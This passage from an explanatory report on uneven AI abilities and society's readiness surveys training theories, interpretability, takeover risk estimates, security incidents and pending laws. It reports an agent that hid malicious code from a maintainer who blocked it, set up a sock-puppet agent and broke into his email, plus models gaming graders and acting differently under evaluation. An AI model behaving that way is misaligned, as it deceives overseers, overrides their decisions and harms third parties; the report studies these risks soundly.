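One proposed cause of this pattern of gaps is the way developers reward models in post-training. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run tests on a piece of code, so a model can practise on huge numbers of them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a field if their pretraining covered the field's knowledge and they can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Models should then be strong at mathematics, programming and games, and weaker where only an experienced person can judge the result.

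The contrast between TasteVal and TASTE fits this prediction, and so do some early opinions of OpenAI's newest models. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expected that model to do best where answers can be verified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that its successor solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. He also found it very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. These are two commentators' impressions, not measurements.

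This cannot be the only cause, because models were uneven before developers trained them in this way. In 2020, GPT-3 did well on complex language tasks but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. Clock reading is also hard to explain with this theory, because models failed at it for years even though a program could have drawn a million clocks and checked every answer. Checkable answers make it possible to train a model on a task this way, but developers still have to decide to do it.

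Morris and colleagues suggest that rewarding checkable answers may make models more jagged, but they did not test this. A researcher could test it by calculating the index for an open model before and after reinforcement learning. The result would again depend on the tasks, since a set of mostly mathematics problems would probably show a different change from a set with few checkable answers.

### What developers choose to train on

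A related explanation is that models are good at whatever their developers train them on most. If so, a gap should close soon after a developer adds suitable data, and models from different developers should have different gaps.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) turned this idea into a formal theory. They define the training pressure on each ability by how much a training step changes it. If a step improves mathematics by 6 units, coding by 3 and planning by 1, the abilities receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the pressure. Shu and Wei argue that concentrated pressure leads to uneven abilities. This is nearly true by definition, since they define the pressure by its effect on the abilities.

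They offer three predictions to test. Uneven pressure early in training should predict uneven abilities later, a larger model trained on the same narrow objective should still have uneven abilities, and adding a separate objective for a neglected ability should restore it. In a small-scale result that agrees with the theory, Tsiokos's networks became better at the one sum their task required and worse at the sums it did not require.

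*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence from larger models. The study asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many different ideas as they could produce on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Anthropic's models did better on these questions than their scores on a similar test of general creativity would suggest. OpenAI's models kept improving on the general test but levelled off on the scientific one. Strengths also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did well in condensed matter physics but less well in nanoscience.

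We would expect such differences if each company's choices shape its models, but the study did not vary the training data, so architecture or something else could be responsible. Stronger models also varied more from question to question. This may be a result of the scoring, since the number of ideas had no upper limit and a model that averages 30 ideas has more room to vary than one that averages 5. The models were also old by late 2026. Mathur and colleagues found a practical use for the unevenness, as combinations of models produced more good ideas than any single model.

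The strongest evidence that data matters would come from training the same model with and without examples of a neglected task. Spelling is one of the few tasks with this kind of test, and missing information about letters explained part of the failure to spell correctly.

### Thought that leaves no trace in text

Some abilities may be hard to train because the necessary data hardly exists. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, point out that models learn mostly from the products of human thought, such as finished texts, which seldom record how someone noticed a mistake or gave up on a bad plan. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. These include monitoring one's own work, adapting to new rules, learning throughout life, finding new explanations, understanding other people, and emotional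 intelligence. The theory predicts that models will remain unreliable at these until developers find data that reveals the underlying process.

In one of their tests, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 for a web application with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models could code a working board but usually filled it with invalid positions. They could have checked the positions with a chess library, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did not try this even after repeated feedback. Mineault and colleagues interpret this as the models failing to monitor their own work, though they accept that newer models may have solved this particular problem.

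They also looked at how success falls as tasks get longer, with length measured by the time a person would need. If a model has the same risk of a fatal mistake every minute and completes half of all one-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The longest tasks it can complete 80% of the time will be 0.32 times as long as the longest it can complete half the time. This ratio is about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, 0.2 for models from GPT-4 on, and 0.04 for people. The table shows what the fitted curves imply for a model or person who completes half of all one-hour tasks.

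| Pattern | Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 10-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of failure | 93% | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 87% | 4% |
| People | 74% | 20% |

On this measure, people do worse than models on short tasks and better on long ones. Mineault and colleagues attribute people's advantage on long tasks to abilities such as noticing and correcting mistakes. They think post-training has given models some of these abilities, but that the remaining gap has not closed since GPT-4. Over the same period, the length of task that the best model completes half the time rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours.

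Differences in skill or motivation between people are a simpler explanation for at least part of the human curve. If half of a group complete nearly every task and the other half give up within minutes, the group's success rate will fall quickly and then level off, even though nobody has recovered from a mistake. Error correction can produce the same shape, so the ratio alone cannot show that people have an ability models lack.

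Mineault and colleagues propose three sources of new training data: mathematical models of how people think, fitted to large studies of behaviour; records of people working through a task, such as their eye movements or what they say when thinking aloud; and brain recordings made during demanding tasks. They suggest first collecting about 500 hours of data to test whether this works. Earlier studies improved some audio and video models by training them on brain activity, but nobody has shown that it makes a general model less jagged.

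The theory has also had one early setback. In August, Mineault and colleagues cited the ARC tests as evidence that models struggle to adapt to unknown rules. A month later, GPT-6 Astra adapted to such rules more efficiently than most people on ARC-AGI-3. Developers can apparently close at least some of these gaps sooner than the theory suggests. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary AI research may solve the problem before neuroscience can contribute much.

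### Distance from a human profile

The last explanation is that models' uneven abilities may be less puzzling than they seem. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness inherently anthropocentric, because people also have uneven abilities and a model counts as jagged only if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from theirs. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers needed relatively little computation for reasoning that people find hard, and much more for perception that people find easy. If difficulty for a machine has little to do with difficulty for a person, there is no reason to expect a system that proves theorems to be able to read clocks.

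If this view is right, gaps should persist even when models are better than people at most things, and their size should depend on which people we compare the models with. The AIME example shows that the choice of people matters, though this follows from how the index works. The 2026 results also fit the view, since models that are superhuman at some research tasks were near chance at judging proposals. But the view doesn't predict which tasks will be hard for models, so it can't replace an explanation based on rewards or data.

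*ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar objection to the word "jagged", calling it imprecise because models' abilities simply follow their training. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but say a sufficiently advanced system might find its own weak points and learn to remove them. Until then, users will have trouble keeping track of what models can't do, because the gaps keep changing. People know what a calculator can't do because that has hardly changed in decades, but a user who learned in March 2026 that models could not work out the rules of a simple game would have been out of date by September.

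## The debate over whether society is ready for such systems

By September 2026, a hospital that had tested a model in March faced the same problem as the user whose knowledge had gone out of date, and so did any parliament that had begun drafting a law in March. Society's readiness for such systems depends on whether users can tell when a system is likely to fail, whether institutions such as hospitals, companies and courts can catch the failures and absorb the damage, and whether governments can act before a danger becomes too large to reverse.

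A society can be ready for these systems in one respect and not in another. The consultants who followed GPT-4's advice and made the wrong recommendation could not tell that the advice was misleading, but a colleague who reread the interview notes might have caught the mistake. A country whose hospitals and companies handle everyday errors well may still take too long to pass a law on these systems.

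### Opacity and the race to inspect models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the best-known argument that society is not ready. He wrote that developers who do not understand how a model works cannot predict which harmful things it might do, and so struggle to rule any of them out. One example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. Developers can find one only by trying prompts until one works, and a failed search does not prove that none exists.

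Because these models are opaque, researchers also lack the evidence that would settle the dispute. A deceptive model would presumably give reassuring answers when questioned, so testers cannot easily show whether the danger is real. Amodei said he could sympathize both with people who found the theoretical case for the danger compelling and with people who found it laughable.

He would bet on researchers being able to diagnose problems reliably in very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems through inspection by 2027. As of late 2026, capability is ahead in the race he described. Inspection still explains only part of what a model does on some prompts, while models produce new mathematical results by the hundred.

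The argument does not show that every use of an opaque system is reckless. Doctors relied on general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked because they could observe the results. Amodei also notes that some lenders cannot use such models for mortgage decisions because the law requires an explanation. In those cases, the law already protects applicants from systems that nobody understands.

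Amodei wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, but he did not ask governments to require inspection, since the methods were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, arguing that a lead of one or two years would let democracies spend some of that time on interpretability. Simon and colleagues also expect lawmakers to find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

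### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made the forecast during three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, in a series hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

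Paul Christiano estimates about a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview, he also gave a one-in-three chance that AI able to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nothing slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If both figures assume the same pace of development, they imply that such a system would have roughly a 30% chance of taking over within that year (0.10 / 0.33 ≈ 0.3). Both figures are one expert's judgments and are not based on measured frequencies.

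His reasons are easier to examine than his numbers. Developers train models to earn high scores, and a model can often earn one without doing what people want. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes his main example, a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent given a challenge posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent hid what it had done and set up a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

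The case shows that a model can deceive people and attack their accounts to complete a task, but not that the model had any goal beyond the task. People found out what this model had done, but we would not hear about a deception that nobody discovered.

Christiano also doubts that governments could respond well. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that a capable system could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between people. If a government then tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether AI, the government or a technology company was to blame. Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Otherwise, he told Patel, China could steal the most advanced system, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they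 saw something going wrong.

### Copies that fail together

Another argument is that, even without a takeover, one flaw can cause failures in many places at once because millions of people use the same few models. Suppose that 100 hospitals use 100 unrelated diagnostic systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any week. On average, one hospital has a fault each week, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. If all 100 use the same system, the average is the same, but about once every two years every hospital has the fault at the same time, with no unaffected hospital nearby to take its patients.

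Using different models helps less than this example suggests, because their errors overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Training on similar data probably contributes to the overlap, as it does with adversarial pictures that fool several networks.

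Failures in ordinary software can cause widespread disruption and still be fixed quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, but most organizations were working again within days. A company that runs an AI model centrally can repair it for every user at once, but it can't do this for an open-weight model because people keep their own copies.

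### The case that ordinary institutions can cope

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, present the main alternative in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They do not mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

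Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the steps between a new capability and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and organizations then adopt the products and change how they work. Suppose a model learns to read X-rays. A company must turn it into a product, a regulator may have to approve it, and hospitals must buy it, train their staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Each step takes time and gives somebody a chance to notice a failure. They therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

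They call this their median expectation and give no probabilities for it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that a normal technology can still surprise people. For example, some harms from chatbots were unexpected, and the election manipulation that many observers had predicted did not happen.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six parts of the theory, beginning with its claim of slow adoption. Adoption figures partly support this objection. VentureBeat reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that 88% of enterprises had adopted AI. Yet the leading models it covered completed only 63% to 70% of the tasks in a test where agents had to talk with a user and operate other software. Those models are now old, and a company can count as an adopter after one small trial. Even so, many organizations clearly did not wait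 for the systems to become reliable.

Slow adoption also doesn't protect against attackers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology. He accepts much of the economic argument but thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it has abilities unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They agree that criminals can use a new capability immediately, without waiting for any organization to change, so their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more.

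Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the history of computer security. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anybody can download them. Defenders ended up benefiting from these programs, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such changes were painful, since at one time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Their remedy is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For biological weapons, this would include checking orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the buyer used AI.

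Some people oppose trying to limit the spread of powerful models. They argue that limits on nuclear weapons could work because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In their view, a government enforcing such limits would soon have to license models and restrict what people may publish.

The short gap between closed and open models is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal. If restrictions provide only a few months' delay, hospitals and power companies must strengthen their defences in about that time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is poor at the legislation, funding and coordination this requires, and that its record on resilience is underwhelming. They show that ordinary institutions could cope if governments prepared them, but not that governments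 have done so.

Gabe and Shimi (2026) are more pessimistic in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*. They argue that people find destructive uses for an invention sooner than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building, and that society can no longer reliably absorb the resulting shocks. The history of flaw-finding programs is a counterexample to the general form of the first claim, since one tool can serve both purposes, but it does not show how long defenders will need this time.

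The deepest disagreement is about AI research. Christiano fears that AI will speed up its own development inside a laboratory, where none of the delays in adoption apply. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of such a sudden acceleration. An August 2026 essay listed in their *At a glance* gives early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The *TasteVal* result from October points the other way, although the test covered only part of research and people had chosen the problems. The evidence does not yet settle the question, but it has moved toward Christiano's view.

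### Readiness for particular uses

A middle position is that society may be ready for some uses and not for others. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, suggest that governments and companies could use a model's profile of strengths and weaknesses to decide which uses society is ready for. A model that is very persuasive but often wrong needs different safeguards from one that is skilled at cyberattacks and easy to jailbreak.

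Morris and colleagues would track both the peaks of a model's capability profile and its floor, the minimum level it reaches across all tasks. A rapidly rising peak would be a sign of a particular danger, and a rising floor would be a sign of a more general one, because an attack on a power grid, for example, takes planning and specialist knowledge as well as programming. Reducing jaggedness could make everyday use safer, because users can predict a smoother model more easily. It could also make loss of control more likely, because a smoother model could carry out a long and harmful plan alone, while an uneven one may need people to fill its gaps, which gives them a chance to stop it. Morris and colleagues say that researchers still have to test how their measures relate to real risks.

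They make a similar prediction about jobs. Uneven models may mostly assist workers, who remain better at some parts of the job. A smooth model might have little effect until it becomes cheaper than a person, and might then replace many workers quickly. A government that watched only employment figures would therefore have little warning.

Users who see a model answer a hard question brilliantly may wrongly trust it on easy ones. Morris and colleagues suggest publishing the profile with each model and having models warn users about tasks they do badly, though they accept that this might confuse people. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a related proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and others to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that succeeds on the same 80% of tasks every time is easier to use safely than one that succeeds on a different 80% each time.

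Events in 2026 offer a partial test of the early-warning idea. In January, Morris and colleagues gave the example of AI suddenly getting better at finding software flaws, which could endanger banks or power grids before their defences caught up. According to VentureBeat, the success rate of leading models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security tasks, had risen from 15% in 2024 to 93%. This improvement was therefore visible months before AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn, but the warning was of little use to organizations that had nobody to act on it.

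In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He also said an authorized person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. On this view, a company might be ready to let a model draft payment orders but not to let it send them.

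Companies already know how to limit what an employee can do, which makes the idea practical. But the comparison is imperfect because a company can run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same flaw and all working faster than a supervisor can read. The agent in Christiano's example also invented a second user to support its request. A rule that two people must approve an action is useless if the agent controls one of them, so a company would have to verify who is approving.

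LawAI, a legal research organization, recommends optionality, meaning that governments should build the capacity to act later without committing to one forecast now. It assumes a real possibility that AI built within ten years would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and that what such systems could do is deeply uncertain. Both camps could accept much of this. Narayanan and Kapoor already list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as common ground. But keeping options open helps only if governments have time to use them, and they may not have it on Christiano's timetable.

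### Checking results without understanding the model

People don't need to understand a system if they can check what it does. The best medical example is a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists usually read only those with the highest score, and one radiologist read the rest with the software's help.

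| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group had no more false alarms, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. The difference in cancers found between screenings was not statistically significant, but the result makes it unlikely that the software was missing many dangerous tumours. Reaching this conclusion did not require knowing how the network recognized a tumour.

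The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding those that would have caused harm early may save lives, but the trial's main figures do not show how many.

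The result applies to one way of combining software and radiologists in one country. A system can lose accuracy when patients or equipment change, as happened with the networks that recognized hospitals from their chest X-rays. Trials are also slow. This one began recruiting in 2021, and its full results came almost five years later. A company that replaces its model every few months could not wait that long for each version.

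Mathematics allows much faster checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% came with code for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. The result does not depend on whether a person or a network wrote the proof, or on how they found it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but they can do this without reading the whole proof.

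That left about 400 manuscripts without such code. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Three in 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within a day. The quick withdrawal shows that correction worked, and also why formal proofs matter when a model can write papers faster than mathematicians can read them.

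Many other tasks have no such test. A lawyer can check that a cited case exists, but experts may disagree about whether the legal advice is good. *TASTE* found that experts also disagree about which research proposals are better. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done.

Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.03%, so a service used a million times aday might fail 300 times a day. To show that a failure is rarer than one in a million, testers would need about three million successful tests, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

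More tests of the same kind do not help if a model can recognize them and behaves differently outside them. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in another of his Toronto lectures that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for.

Having one model check another is cheaper than employing experts, but its value depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases. If the checker misses 10% of these errors, 0.5% of all answers are wrong but pass the check. If the two models learned from similar data and the checker misses 60% of the errors, that figure rises to 3%.

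### Software security in autumn 2026

Computer security has been the hardest test of society's readiness so far, and the results are mixed. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so twice as many flaws would mean about twice as many exploited.

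Finding flaws has turned out to be easier than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the reported flaws were marked as fixed. Maintainers may have repaired others without the ledger showing it, and not every flaw is dangerous. Still, this kind of bottleneck is a problem for the resilience argument, because finding a flaw doesn't protect defenders until somebody installs a repair.

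Hurried repairs cause new failures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted another weekly rise in computer incidents in November. Most came with assurances that there had been no attack and that either AI traffic had overloaded a system or an urgent repair had crashed it. He was plainly sceptical of some of these assurances and did not count the incidents.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre offers the most encouraging judgment. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar defences still work.

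Organizations do not necessarily use those defences, and some clinics and town halls may lack the staff or money to do so. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

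Broader counts of harm are harder to interpret. VentureBeat cites the AI Index's figure of 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But people also used AI much more in 2025, and journalists may have reported more of what went wrong. Without knowing how often people used the systems, we cannot tell whether each use became riskier.

### Laws and commitments in December 2026

In the United States, the main national rules for the most advanced models are still voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines implement September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month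 after the deadline for hiring auditors.

Auditors could still learn much that the public cannot. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell 17 points to 40, according to VentureBeat. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 models without their training code. An audit will help outsiders only if the auditor can see such material and is allowed to report what it finds.

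Three major proposals to regulate AI were before Congress in early December. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Distinctive measure |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards |
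| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would apply only from the middle of 2028, more than halfway through Christiano's three years and well after the year for which he gives a 10% risk. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

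Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extraordinary measures applies only partly to these proposals. They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected harms, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Requiring approval before release would do the first two. But if Congress debated the requirement and passed it as a law, it would not bypass normal lawmaking, and companies and citizens would have a chance to object.

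The European Union has binding rules on AI but has delayed some of the most important ones. Its AI Act places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The first of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028. The same amendment banned, from December 2026, apps that create fake nude pictures of people. Legislators acted faster on this easily recognized harm than on the high-risk duties, which require companies to assess systems that nobody fully understands.

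### What experts and the public expect

Many experts share the worry about opacity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them answered a question about whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and only 20% of that group thought it more likely than not.

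Their answers about catastrophe depended on the wording. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median was 5%. Another group estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more probable. The groups contained different people, but chance is unlikely to explain a twofold difference. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

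This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, in a July 2024 essay, that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Their objection is strong if a policy would be right at 10% and wrong at 5%, but weaker for precautions that would be worthwhile at either figure, such as stopping the theft of a dangerous model.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a 2026 statement in which about 1,337 employees of the major Western laboratories asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. The concern therefore extends well beyond a few prominent speakers, but because the signatories chose to sign, we can't tell from their number what share of employees agree.

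The public is worried too. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In the same survey, 53% had little or no confidence that they could tell AI-made content from content made by people. Someone who does not know that an answer came from a model has less reason to check it, although recognizing AI-made content is a different skill from spotting an AI's mistakes.

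An earlier Pew survey questioned 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October of that year. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about government. In both, a majority (58% of the public and 56% of the experts) worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Most also had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively, including 62% of the public and 53% of the experts. Both surveys predate the White House accord and the attacks of autumn 2026, so opinion may have changed since.
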